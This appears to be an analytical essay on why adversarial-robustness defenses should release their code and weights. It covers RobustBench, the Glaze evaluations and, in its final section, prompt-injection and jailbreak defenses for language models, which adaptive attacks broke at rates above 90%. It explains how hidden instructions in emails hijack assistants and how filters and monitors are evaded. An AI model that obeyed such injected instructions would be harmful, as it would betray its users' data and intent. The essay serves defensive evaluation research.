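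Most models on the leaderboard are also in the zoo. The software page lists 162 defended models for the four main tracks, each of which combines a set of pictures with a limit on how much an attacker can change them. *VanillaBench* counted 186 on the leaderboard in July 2026. Almost all of the difference is in the main CIFAR-10 track, with its limit of 8 steps per pixel value, which has 75 models in the zoo and 98 on the leaderboard. Some authors did not want their models in the zoo, and the maintainers had not yet added others, so a model's absence doesn't necessarily mean its weights are private.

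The zoo has few weak models. In late 2020, RobustBench listed 45 defenses on its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and 12 of them scored 40.22% or less, including four below 2%. None of these 12 is in the zoo, where the weakest defended model on this track scores 41.44%. Croce and colleagues describe the zoo as a collection of the most robust models, so the omission is presumably deliberate. Anyone who tries a new attack only on the zoo is testing it on defenses that have already held up fairly well.

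Researchers' choice of targets further narrows the range of defenses that get evaluated. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers commonly test new attacks on two well-known models, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES. Both are public and have survived many evaluations. On the first, the best and second-best attacks on the leaderboard differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Another attack on that model will probably reveal very little about it, while many other defenses have had no outside attack.

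### What fills the leaderboard

The best entries in 2021 were variants of adversarial training, improved with extra data, early stopping or weight averaging. Such models and additions to them still hold most of the top places on the main CIFAR-10 track. The entry conditions exclude many of the alternatives, so the rankings don't show that adversarial training is the only approach that works. The attacks on those alternatives are better evidence that it is.

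The leaderboard seems to have almost stopped growing. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* found no model on it newer than 2024. As of August 2025, the project's code had last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. There may be fewer new defenses of this kind, authors may have stopped submitting them, or the maintainers may have less time.

The top-ranked model on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 track is still the one that Bartoldson's team published in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses it and three other ranked models as baselines. To save computing time, the paper runs only part of AutoAttack on a quarter of the images, and its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Such a quick retest is possible because the models' weights are public.

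*VanillaBench* names a different model as the most robust because it uses only the results of AutoAttack. That model has an extra component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal values and can be added after training. On all four tracks, the addition seems to help until someone uses a better attack:

| Track | Original model | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest listed figure |
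|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel value | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the overall change | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

RobustBench attributes the lower figure for the main CIFAR-10 track to a gradient attack with BPDA, and its CIFAR-100 table has the same note. In the other two rows, the original model is inferred from matching architectures and nearly equal accuracy on unaltered images. Apparent gains of 1.6 to 2.6 points became losses of 0.4 to 0.6 points.

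MeanSparse had met the entry conditions, so they don't guarantee that AutoAttack will be accurate. An adaptive attack was still necessary, and anyone can repeat it because the modified models are in the model zoo.

### RobustML

An older site, RobustML, lists white-box defenses with public code, whatever their mechanism. Next to the authors' claims, it has a column for outside analyses that also have public code. The site lists five of the seven ICLR 2018 defenses with obfuscated gradients, and RobustBench's conditions would probably exclude all five. However, RobustBench accepts models with private weights, which would not meet RobustML's openness requirement.

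RobustML's main list has 17 entries from 14 papers, the newest from NeurIPS 2019. A separate list of preprints has five entries from four papers. The site doesn't run its own attacks. Croce and colleagues call it a valuable contribution but say it depends entirely on volunteers, who don't submit enough evaluations.

Three papers on RobustML's two lists were also on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard in late 2020. One claimed 46% accuracy on altered pictures and scored 44.04% under RobustBench's test. Another claimed 53.82%, for a slightly smaller limit on the changes, and scored 49.12%. The third claimed 32.32% and scored 0.28%, although the two figures may belong to different models, because accuracy on unaltered pictures also differs by about 1.5 points. All three had public code, but readers could not have told from RobustML's claims alone which paper would score so far below its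 claim.

### What the examined defenses can tell us about the rest

Suppose that outsiders properly evaluate a share $r$ of all defenses and break a share $b$ of those. Write $u$ for the share of the remaining defenses that would break if someone evaluated them equally well. The break rate among all defenses is then

$$B = rb + (1-r)u.$$

Nobody knows $u$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the most that follows from the evaluations is

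$$rb \ \le\ B\ \le\ rb + 1 - r.$$

If outsiders evaluate 30% of defenses and break 90% of those, the share of all defenses that can be broken is between 27% and 97%. Most defenses could therefore be sound, though a reader who hears that 90% of evaluated defenses failed will probably assume that about 90% of all defenses would fail.

The interval is $1-r$ wide, regardless of $b$. Stronger attacks on the same defenses can raise $b$ and move the interval up, but only evaluating more defenses makes it narrower. Carlini's team chose 211 defenses with code, and 46 of them ran. Even a perfect evaluation of those 46 would leave an interval 78 percentage points wide.

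The interval is hard to narrow by argument because selection can push $b$ above or below $u$. Attackers who want an instructive paper choose defenses with interesting flaws, which makes $b$ higher than $u$. RobustBench excludes defenses that tend to mask gradients, which makes $b$ lower than $u$ among its entries. Authors who doubt their results may withhold the files, which also raises $u$.

The choice of defenses can greatly affect the measured break rate. Tramèr's team substantially reduced the claimed robustness of 100% of the defenses it chose, while AutoAttack made large corrections to only 27% of the figures it rechecked. Part of this difference comes from the team's use of adaptive attacks. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the break rate for the whole field.

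### What authors stand to gain and lose

Authors who release a defense make it easier for someone to publish a break, while a withheld defense can keep its claimed number for years. A simple model shows when this would matter. Let $q$ be the authors' own estimate of the probability that a good outside attack would break the defense. Let $p_1$ be the chance of such an attack if they release the files and $p_0$ the chance if they don't. If a published break costs them $L$ and release brings other benefits worth $G$, then release pays when

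$$G > q\,(p_1-p_0)\,L.$$

With invented values of $G=1$, $L=10$ and $p_1-p_0=0.2$, authors benefit from release only if $q$ is below 0.5. Authors who think their defense will probably fail then have a reason to withhold it, even if they reported their results honestly. If authors behave this way, the withheld defenses will be worse on average than the released ones, and outsiders will have more trouble measuring the difference.

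Releasing code and models has real disadvantages for authors. Most of the large corrections in the AutoAttack study concerned public models. The late-2020 leaderboard listed one published defense at 0.00%, directly above an ordinary undefended network with the same score. Authors who had kept their code and models private would usually have avoided such a listing, unless someone rebuilt their defense.

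The benefits of release can also be large. A high place on the leaderboard is good publicity, and USENIX Security now makes acceptance depend on sharing artifacts. Other researchers also build on models they can download, as MeanSparse needed to do. For the best defenses, $G$ is probably large and $q$ small, so their authors have little reason to hesitate to release them.

It is unclear how many authors make this calculation. Many may withhold code only because tidying it takes time and the paper is already finished. If so, the withheld defenses need not be worse than the others, and a conference could get many of them released by asking before acceptance.

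### Possible remedies

One remedy that takes almost no effort is for readers and reviewers to treat a robustness figure as untested until outsiders have evaluated the defense. A table in a new paper would then mark a withheld defense "untested" and not rank its claimed 60% above another defense's confirmed 50%. This would remove much of the advantage of withholding. It could also lead to further releases, because once researchers release the best withheld defenses, readers have more reason to doubt the rest, and researchers with the next-best defenses have more reason to release theirs.

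If only readers gave less weight to untested robustness figures, authors would probably still have too little incentive to release their code and models. Reviewers accept a paper before outsiders have attacked the defense, and acceptance brings the authors much of their reward. Reviewers would therefore also have to give untested figures less weight, or make release a condition of acceptance.

The ICLR 2018 defenses provide a rough check on the rule. Athalye's team at least partly broke four of the five defenses without complete code and could not reduce the claimed robustness of the fifth. It would have been fair to call all five "untested", but a stricter rule that treats unreleased defenses as broken would have been wrong about at least one. Accepting claims once the code was public would also have worked badly, since most of the defenses with complete code broke too.

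So the label should depend on an outside evaluation, not just on releasing the files that make one possible. Otherwise authors could meet the requirement with code that nobody else can run, which is what 165 of the 211 defenses in Carlini's selection had, mostly unintentionally. RobustBench already has a limited version of the outside evaluation rule, marking figures as unverified when authors have not supplied weights. Defenses that fail its entry conditions would need a separate list with adaptive attacks, which is roughly what RobustML tried to provide. RobustML lacked people to do the evaluations, but AI agents might now be able to do some of them.

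Authors could address software decay by publishing a container, which packages the code with the exact versions of the libraries it needs. A container and the trained weights together would deal with most of the problems Carlini's team reported, because the container preserves the libraries and other dependencies and the weights make training unnecessary. Containers also age, since they still rely on the computer's graphics hardware and drivers, but they should last longer than a list of instructions. Making one takes perhaps a few hours while everything still works on the authors' own machine, and it can save each later analyst at least that much time.

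None of these measures would quickly reveal how many of the existing defenses are sound. A random sample would. Suppose that outsiders have evaluated 30% of defenses and broken 90% of those, as before, and that a team now picks 20 of the remaining defenses at random, evaluates them all and breaks 18. A standard 95% interval for $u$ then runs from about 70% to 97%, and the range for the whole field becomes

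$$0.27+0.7\times 0.70 = 76\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.27+0.7\times 0.97 = 95\%,$$

compared with 27% to 97% without the sample. The team would have to evaluate every defense it drew, including dull ones and those without code, because skipping the awkward cases would bring back the original problem. If all 20 lacked code and rebuilding took five times as long as evaluation, the job would take as much work as evaluating 120 defenses that already ran.

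## Reasons for withholding a defense, and the replies

Researchers who expect their defense to break gain by withholding it, but they can hardly give that as a reason. People instead say that release helps real attackers, that nobody can recall a tool already in use, that the weights carry private or licensed data, that the code has commercial value, and that cleaning the code takes time. Most of these reasons apply to only one file. A good reason for keeping weights private, for example, seldom justifies withholding the code. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in a law review that openness in AI can be partial and that law could support more precise choices about which components to open.

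### Helping real attackers

The best argument for secrecy is that most real attackers have little skill or patience. Secrecy won't stop an expert, but an obstacle that an expert could overcome in an afternoon may keep nearly all attackers out, and users are safer for as long as it does.

Authors who claim white-box robustness can't argue that secrecy slows attackers, because they have already assumed an attacker with the code and weights. Other authors can, but secrecy also slows the analysts who would warn users. In a hypothetical case, an analyst with the code and weights would find a flaw in month 6 and publish it. Without them, attackers would find it in month 12 and the analyst in month 18. Secrecy would then give users six more months of protection, followed by six months of trusting a defense that no longer works.

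Whether that is a good trade depends on what users would do with a warning and on whether secrecy delays analysts or attackers more. Analysts can study hundreds of other defenses, while an attacker with money at stake wants to beat this one. Missing code therefore probably deters more analysts than attackers, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Two tests for a secret

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract any information about it. They apply these two tests to fresh randomness and to a fixed vector, and they rule out keeping the algorithm secret. It is harder to judge whether a defender may withhold the trained weights.

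| Secret | Easy to replace? | Impossible to extract by querying? | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers drawn afresh for each input | yes | yes, since old numbers don't help to predict new ones | yes |
| One fixed vector added to every output | yes | no | no |
| The algorithm | no | doubtful | no |
| The trained weights | usually not | contestable | contestable |

The fixed vector fails because of a subtraction. If the network's normal output is $f(x)$ and the defender adds a hidden vector $v$, the attacker sees $o(x)=f(x)+v$. Everything except $v$ is public, so the attacker can compute $f(x)$ and then

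$$v = o(x)-f(x).$$

One query is enough. The defender can draw a new vector in an instant, but it will last only until the next query.

An algorithm fails the first test, regardless of the second, because replacing it means inventing another defense, and every user of the old one is exposed in the meantime. Fresh random numbers pass both tests, so keeping them secret is reasonable, though randomized defenses have often failed anyway.

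Weights that take weeks to train can't be replaced quickly. New weights also may not help much, because Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, even one with a different architecture and training set. A company that retrains a small filter every night could make a better case for withholding its weights than one that trains a large model once a year.

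Whether weights pass the second test depends on how strictly one reads "any information". Read literally, they fail, because every output depends on them. A more useful question is whether an attacker can learn enough from queries to do nearly as much damage as with the weights. In the comparison by Dong's team, queries were enough against an adversarially trained model but not, at least with the attacks they tried, against the defense that adds noise inside the network. Queries can sometimes recover weights directly, too. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) recounts stealing part of a language model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI changed its service before he published, which blocked that attack.

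### Private data, commercial value and untidy code

Releasing a trained model may also reveal some of its training data. Carlini describes recovering some of the training data from released models trained on private data. A hospital that trained a defense on patients' scans would therefore have a good reason to withhold the weights, and this seems to be the strongest of the five reasons.

The risk that a model's weights will reveal private training data doesn't justify withholding the code. Most defenses in this literature are trained on public collections such as CIFAR-10, where the problem doesn't arise. A hospital that trained its model on private images could run the same code on public ones, report the accuracy of both models and release the one trained on public images. An attack on that model would not strictly refute the claim about the private one, but it would test the method. Keeping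 the weights on a server doesn't make the data safe either, since Carlini and his co-authors extracted training data from ChatGPT through its public interface. If the data is licensed, the authors need to find out whether the licence restricts the weights or only the images.

The commercial reason for withholding a defense is that a competitor could copy for free what the company paid to develop. Glacis, which sells software for enforcing rules on other systems, makes its standard and policy language open source but shows its enforcement engine only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. It says that a rival could clone the engine if it were public, but that buyers in healthcare and finance need to inspect how it works.

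Inspection under such an agreement can satisfy a buyer, but it is less useful to everyone else, because the agreement may prevent an inspector from publishing a break, and the owner decides who gets to look. A company that wants to sell a defense can reasonably accept those limits. If it also wants readers of a research paper to believe a robustness figure, it is asking them to rely on a test they can't repeat. It could release the version in the paper under a licence that forbids commercial use, though this won't stop a competitor from learning from the code.

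Cleaning code does take time, and the authors spend it while other people benefit. Suppose that tidying takes a week, evaluating the defense takes a week, and rebuilding it takes five times as long as evaluating it. Tidying then saves time overall if the expected number of outside analysts is more than

$$\frac{1\ \text{week}}{5\ \text{weeks}} = 0.2.$$

Tidying code before release may not be worth the effort for many defenses, since outsiders never publish an attack on most of them. This objection has some force against a demand for tidy code, but very little against a demand for the code as it stands. Carlini and colleagues asked in 2019 for a release that outsiders can easily install and run, and untidy code can meet that request. Releasing the code as it stands also reduces the risk of bugs introduced during tidying.

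### Tools that people already use

Most defenses in research papers have no users, so breaking one embarrasses its authors but harms nobody else. But when people depend on a defense and can't undo what they did while relying on it, its developers may feel that they should hide the code for as long as possible. The same facts could also justify letting outsiders attack the defense before anyone relies on it.

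Glaze is the best-documented case. Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago built it to protect artists from style mimicry, in which someone trains an image generator further on a few of an artist's pictures so that it produces new ones in the same style. Before posting a picture, the artist uses Glaze to make small changes that people should barely notice but that should cause a generator to learn a different style. Here the artist uses adversarial changes as a defense, and the attacker is the imitator who wants to train on the pictures anyway.

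The Glaze Project gives its program away and has published a paper describing it. The program runs offline, so no art goes back to the developers. Since August 2023 the project has also run WebGlaze, a free, invitation-only service for artists without a suitable computer. It withheld the source code "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". Commercial value played no part in that decision, since the project has no business model and research grants pay for its servers.

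On the same page, the Glaze Project says that Glaze is not a permanent solution, that a future algorithm could leave protected art vulnerable, and that it does little for styles that generators have already learned well. The project also says its team tested Glaze extensively and believes it is the strongest tool of its kind.

Imitators were trying to bypass the defense soon after its first release in March 2023. The slides that Shan (2023) presented that summer already show such attempts "in the wild". The paper appeared at USENIX Security two years before the conference made sharing a condition of acceptance. A similar submission today would need a reason for withholding the code that satisfied the reviewers.

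### The 2024 evaluation

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, 2024) is the most thorough outside test of Glaze. It also tests two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, using their original code. Glaze had no public codebase and its developers "were unable to share one", so the team ran the Windows program as a black box.

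The experiment used 18 protected pictures from each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. It tested four methods of getting round the protection, and imitation with no such method. In each case, a generator trained on an artist's protected pictures produced images for ten prompts. Five people then compared each image with one from a generator trained on the unprotected originals. The success rate is the share of these 50 judgements that favoured the image from the generator trained on protected pictures. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, while very strong protection would bring the rate close to 0%.

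The best method had a median success rate above 40% against every tool. It did about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%). It used techniques that existed before the tools came out, and the imitator didn't need access to the tools' code.

Glaze did badly even when nobody tried to get round it. With an ordinary training script, 30% of judgements favoured the imitation from protected art. The original evaluation had asked people a different question, whether an imitation was successful, and they had accepted 6% of imitations from protected art and rejected 4% of those from unprotected art. A person can prefer the first kind only if it succeeds or the second kind fails, so the corresponding success rate was at most

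$$6\% + 4\% = 10\%.$$

Hönig and colleagues asked the developers about the gap, and the developers shared the training script from their own evaluation. It differed from the ordinary script mainly in its software library, model and settings. Artists cannot control which script an imitator uses, so a protection that depends on the script is fragile. A reader of the original paper would have had trouble discovering this dependence without the developers' script.

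One of the team's results is weaker than it may look. The team also let the imitator try all four methods and keep the best image, which beat the single image from unprotected art. If five images are equally good on average and vary independently, the best of the five will be among any given four 80% of the time. We should therefore expect a rate above 50% even if each method does somewhat worse than training on unprotected art, so the figures for single methods are better evidence. The team also used paid online workers as judges, because most of the artists it approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses.

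Hönig and colleagues argue that such tools give artists a false sense of security. Artists who trust a tool may post work that they would otherwise have kept offline. Protection varies a lot from artist to artist, and artists cannot check how well a tool protects their own style. The team thinks that developers who publicise a tool widely owe users an exceptionally high degree of confidence that it works. Closed code makes that harder to provide. When version 2.0 of Glaze came out, the team again had only the Windows program, "that uses unknown parameters". They tried it on one artist's work and found that it gave no better protection.

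Secrecy doesn't seem to have helped Glaze, since the two tools with available code fared about as badly. Outsiders could still evaluate Glaze, but they couldn't study its code and design an attack around it, so their figures may still overstate the protection.

### The developers' answer

The Glaze Project thanked the team for its rigorous testing and for sharing its findings before publication. It confirmed that the best attack significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0, but objected that the attack often damages the picture, especially faces and textured art. Participants in the 2024 study judged image quality separately from style, and the two sets of results were very similar. The damage therefore can't have been severe in most of those images, though an artist might notice more than the participants did.

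These first tests used the developers' own version of the attack. They had checked that it reproduced the paper's results on samples from Glaze 1.1, and they described it as accurate to the best of their knowledge. When the attack's creators later shared their code, the Glaze Project found that it gave better images than its own version, and added those results to its note. Without that code, the developers had underestimated the attack while they worked on an update against it, just as attackers can misjudge a defense when its code is missing.

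The year before, another team had also published an attack, called IMPRESS, and shared its code with the developers. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, used that code to show several limitations of the attack, including, according to Hönig and colleagues, a limited effect on artists who are not historically famous. The 2024 study found that very similar methods do work on such artists. In both disputes, the developers could answer because the attackers had given them code, while the attackers had no Glaze code to examine.

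The main disagreement is over whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze Project compares Glaze with virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful but imperfect. Imitators harm artists every day, and a tool that works for a while prevents some of that harm. This is a fair point, and the developers had told users that the protection might not last. However, updating a virus scanner also protects the files already on a computer, while updating Glaze does not protect pictures that imitators have already downloaded.

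The University of Cambridge (2025) has since announced LightShed, which its researchers developed with colleagues in Darmstadt and San Antonio. LightShed can detect images protected by these tools and remove the protection, having learned what the changes look like from publicly available examples. The university reports a 99.98% detection rate for NightShade, a companion tool to Glaze that tries to corrupt a generator's training. That figure comes from an announcement by one of the universities involved and doesn't cover Glaze.

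LightShed bears on the second test for secrets. The developers can hide their code, but artists publicly post the protected pictures it produces. The Glaze Project had argued that its changes are hard to undo partly because they differ from one picture to the next. For NightShade, at least, the changes evidently had enough in common for a program to learn them.

TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) reports 8.8 million downloads of the two tools and calls LightShed "a wake-up call". Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who heads the university's security laboratory, offers to work with other researchers and artists on stronger protection. By September 2026, the Glaze Project had reached version 2.2.

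### Coordinated disclosure

When security researchers find a flaw in a system that people use, they can take a middle course by telling the developers privately, giving them time to fix it, and then publishing. Agreeing on a publication date prevents the developers from keeping the flaw secret forever.

Carlini decides how long to wait by asking whether a fix would protect anyone. OpenAI could change ChatGPT for all users at once, so he and his co-authors gave it 90 days to stop the extraction of training data. When they found a cheap way to plant malicious pictures in public training sets, they first told the maintainers, who added a check. He kept quiet for four years about a flaw in his university's enrolment system because its builders had left and students couldn't stop using it, so a warning would have helped only attackers. With image-classifier defenses in 2018, he only told the authors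 and checked his results for errors, because hardly anyone was using machine-learning models in practice.

Carlini counts the flaw in Glaze among those that nobody can patch. The program is easy to update, but artists lose control of a picture once they post it. They can protect it again and replace it on their own site, as the developers suggest, but an imitator may have saved the old copy or find it in an archive. Carlini and his co-authors therefore did not wait for an update before publishing, though they sent the developers a draft to check for errors. The developers still released version 2.1 in response.

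Carlini considers early publication "strictly better" in such a case. Suppose that artists have already posted $S$ works with the weak protection and post another $w$ each day. Publishing now leaves $S$ works exposed, and publishing after $D$ days leaves

$$S + wD.$$

Waiting makes the number larger, but it may also protect the first $S$ works for another $D$ days from imitators who don't yet know the method. "Strictly better" is right only if those days have no value. He was probably close to right about Glaze, because the method used ordinary tools that imitators could have tried already, and a patient imitator could save pictures and wait. For a flaw that takes rare skill to find, a short delay might do more good than harm.

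Developers can use the same procedure before release by giving the code and weights to several independent analysts, agreeing on a date for publishing the findings, and launching the tool only afterwards. The trapdoor defense's developers did part of this when they sent Carlini their code two months before their conference. For a tool like Glaze, only private notice before release comes early enough to protect every picture.

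## Defenses for language models, open and hosted

Companies that run large language models keep the weights on their own servers, so they often rely on a few chosen outsiders to test the models. A model's defenses may be part of its weights, instructions in the prompt or separate filters, but other outsiders see only the text that comes back.

Many of these defenses target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read. For example, an assistant summarising an inbox might forward a private message because one of the emails contained an instruction to do so. Other defenses target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden.

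### Meta SecAlign

In *Meta SecAlign* (2025), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues argue that research on prompt injection needs an open model with a built-in defense. OpenAI and Google had trained such defenses into commercial models, but outsiders lacked the code and data to reproduce them and the weights to run gradient attacks. The team, from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, released two defended versions of Meta's Llama models for non-commercial research, along with the training code. David Wagner, a co-author, had to rebuild seven detectors with Carlini in 2017.

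To train the defense, the team took requests that come with a piece of text and inserted an unrelated instruction into the text. They then trained the model to prefer its normal answer over an answer to the inserted instruction. They also added a separate slot to the model's input format for text that it should not obey. The training learns a correction to the original weights, so that each affected block $W$ becomes

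$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices, $r$ is their size, and users can change $\alpha$. In the larger model $r$ is 32, so the team's $\alpha$ of 8 adds a quarter of $BA$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 restores the undefended model.

The larger model has 70 billion weights, but this training took only seven hours on eight processors because it started from a public model and changed a small part of it. An outsider could therefore use the code to make a similar model without much computing time. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model whose original weights are secret.

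AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, some with hidden instructions in the data. Chen and colleagues report that attacks on it succeeded 14.7% of the time against the original 70-billion-parameter model and 1.9% against the defended one. Three months after the release, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a 96% success rate on a subset of the same benchmark.

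A later version of *Meta SecAlign* acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. It also reports that, on a simpler test, the team's own gradient attack succeeded 98.1% of the time against the original model and 47.1% against the defended one. The defense helps, but much less than one would expect from the 1.9% figure.

An earlier defense from an overlapping team did poorly in the same comparison. *SecAlign* (2024) claimed strong security, even against optimized attacks, without making the model less useful. When Chen and colleagues applied that method to the 70-billion-weight model, the gradient attack succeeded 53.8% of the time. The model also completed only 6.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 59.8% before the defense. This problem had gone unnoticed because researchers had mostly tested such defenses on much smaller models.

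### What a complete release contains

To check an attack on an image classifier, a program only has to compare two labels. Testing a language-model defense involves more parts. Let $M_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, and $p$ the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A filter gives each input $x$ a suspicion score $s(x)$ and blocks it if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. A grader $g$ then reads the response and returns 1 if the attack achieved its aim and 0 if not. The attack success rate over $n$ attempts is

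$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s(x_i)\le\tau\right]\; g\big(M_\theta(p,x_i)\big).$$

The measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. To reproduce it, an outsider needs the weights, system prompt, filter, threshold, grader and inputs, because each can change the result.

Chen and colleagues warn that their models need the exact input format used in training, which is included in the released files. They left out the model's default system prompt in most tests, because omitting it usually made attacks less successful and the model more useful. Someone who downloads the weights and keeps the default prompt, or uses a different $\alpha$, may measure a higher attack success rate than the paper reports without having tested the setup it describes.

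A paper can easily leave out a filter's threshold, $\tau$, which can make almost any filter look secure. Lowering $\tau$ blocks more attacks but also more harmless text, and a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Nasr and colleagues tested a filter called PIGuard that resisted their attacks better than most, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. They doubt whether PIGuard would keep its partial resistance at a threshold users would accept.

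The grader is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it recognises 90% of real successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes. If the true success rate is 2%, the measured rate will be

$$0.9\times 0.02+0.05\times 0.98 = 6.7\%,$$

more than three times too high. A grader that misses half of the real successes would report a true rate of 96% as about 48%. Nasr and colleagues found automated graders unreliable, partly because an automated attack can learn to please the grader without achieving anything, so they checked their attacks by hand. An outsider who can't get the original grader won't know whether a different result comes from the defense or from the scoring.

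The choice of test inputs matters too. In one test, the first version of *Meta SecAlign* tried three ways of strengthening each hidden instruction, and the later version tried six. The reported attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model, rose from 57.2% to 81.7%. The additional variants probably explain much of the increase, but Google may also have changed the service in the meantime. Readers can run both tests on the same model with the released Meta weights, but not with Gemini.

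### Twelve defenses and a stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. They left out designs in which the model fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would inevitably fail on most of the chosen tasks. The paper's results therefore don't apply to these designs, which work only for a limited set of tasks.

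The team seldom used the weights to compute gradients, and ran a gradient attack on only one defense, a prompting method called RPO. That attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for an attack without gradients. Most of their automated attacks used the defended system's responses and scores, including the filters' suspicion scores. In some experiments, the attacking model also received the method section of the defense's paper. The team allowed itself a lot of computation because it wanted to know whether the defenses worked, not how much computation was needed to break them.

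The success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve defenses, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. It was 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, and against StruQ, an earlier defense by some of the people behind *Meta SecAlign*. Chawin Sitawarin, a member of the attack team, had also helped develop StruQ, so that result doesn't come entirely from outsiders.

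Seven of the defenses can be added to an existing model. Their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro show how little a fixed set of attacks reveals:

| Added defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the automated search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
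| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The search was limited to 800 queries per task, and the medians exclude tasks on which it never succeeded. PIGuard and MELON look perfect when tested only with the fixed attack.

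The paper also contains a rare comparison of the same attack with and without knowledge of a defense. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing specific about the defense and 95% when it had full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, so the share of tasks that withstood the attack fell from 24% to 5%. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the paper and the code, because the attacker had both, but it suggests that an analyst with neither would considerably overestimate the robustness of a defense like this one.

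Access to the weights seems to have been less important for breaking these defenses than for breaking image classifiers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable and preferred attacks that work directly on the text. This may already be changing, since the gradient attack from *Claudini* has since broken Meta SecAlign. Having the weights also lets an analyst make as many queries as the hardware allows, on a model that nobody will change during the analysis.

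A defense may still have some practical value even if attacks have a high success rate after hundreds of attempts. The search needed a median of 37 queries against Meta SecAlign and 14 against the undefended Llama model. That difference might protect some users if a service notices repeated attacks and suspends the account, but this is a much weaker claim than the original figure seemed to support.

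### Queries to a hosted safeguard

Model Armor, a commercial Google service, is the only proprietary filter among the four, and the attack still succeeded against it. A break found through queries is as valid as one found with the weights, because it shows that the service failed on a real input.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the search succeeded 75% of the time without an added defense and 56% of the time with Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have raised their success rates against GPT-5 Mini. An analyst with the code and weights could check the failed attempts for masked gradients or a badly chosen score. An analyst who can only send queries can't make these checks, which is also true for image classifiers.

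Limits on queries can also make a safeguard look better than it is. For Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed more than about 22 queries. If Google had cut the analysts off at that point, they would have measured a success rate of about

$$0.5\times 90\% = 45\%.$$

The service would have been no more secure against an attacker with several accounts.

An analyst with only query access also has no fixed version to test. The owner can change the model, the filter or the threshold at any time, and later analysts then can't repeat the experiment. Edits to Sabre's repository caused a similar problem, but Carlini could at least read the changes.

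### Bounties and vetted testers

Software companies have for years paid bug bounties to outsiders who find and report flaws, often with legal protection for those who follow the rules. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reported that general-purpose AI did not yet have comparable incentives or protection. This matters more for hosted models than for open ones, which analysts can download and attack without affecting anyone else. Attacking a hosted model on a company's servers may break the company's terms of use.

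Nasr and colleagues ran a competition, much like a bounty, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. So a well-run bounty can find flaws that a good automated attack misses.

Its success rates mean very little, though, because people made different numbers of attempts and a few skilled or persistent participants can change the average a lot. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no added defense and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, but the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

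A bounty that nobody wins is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that $n$ independent attempts all fail, and that each had the same chance $p$ of success. The usual 95% upper limit on $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 failed attempts, the success rate $p$ could still be 0.1%, which would give the next 3,000 attempts a 95% chance of including a success. That estimate assumes that future attackers are no better than the people who entered. Participants with the code and weights could rule out more, because they could look for the cause of each failure.

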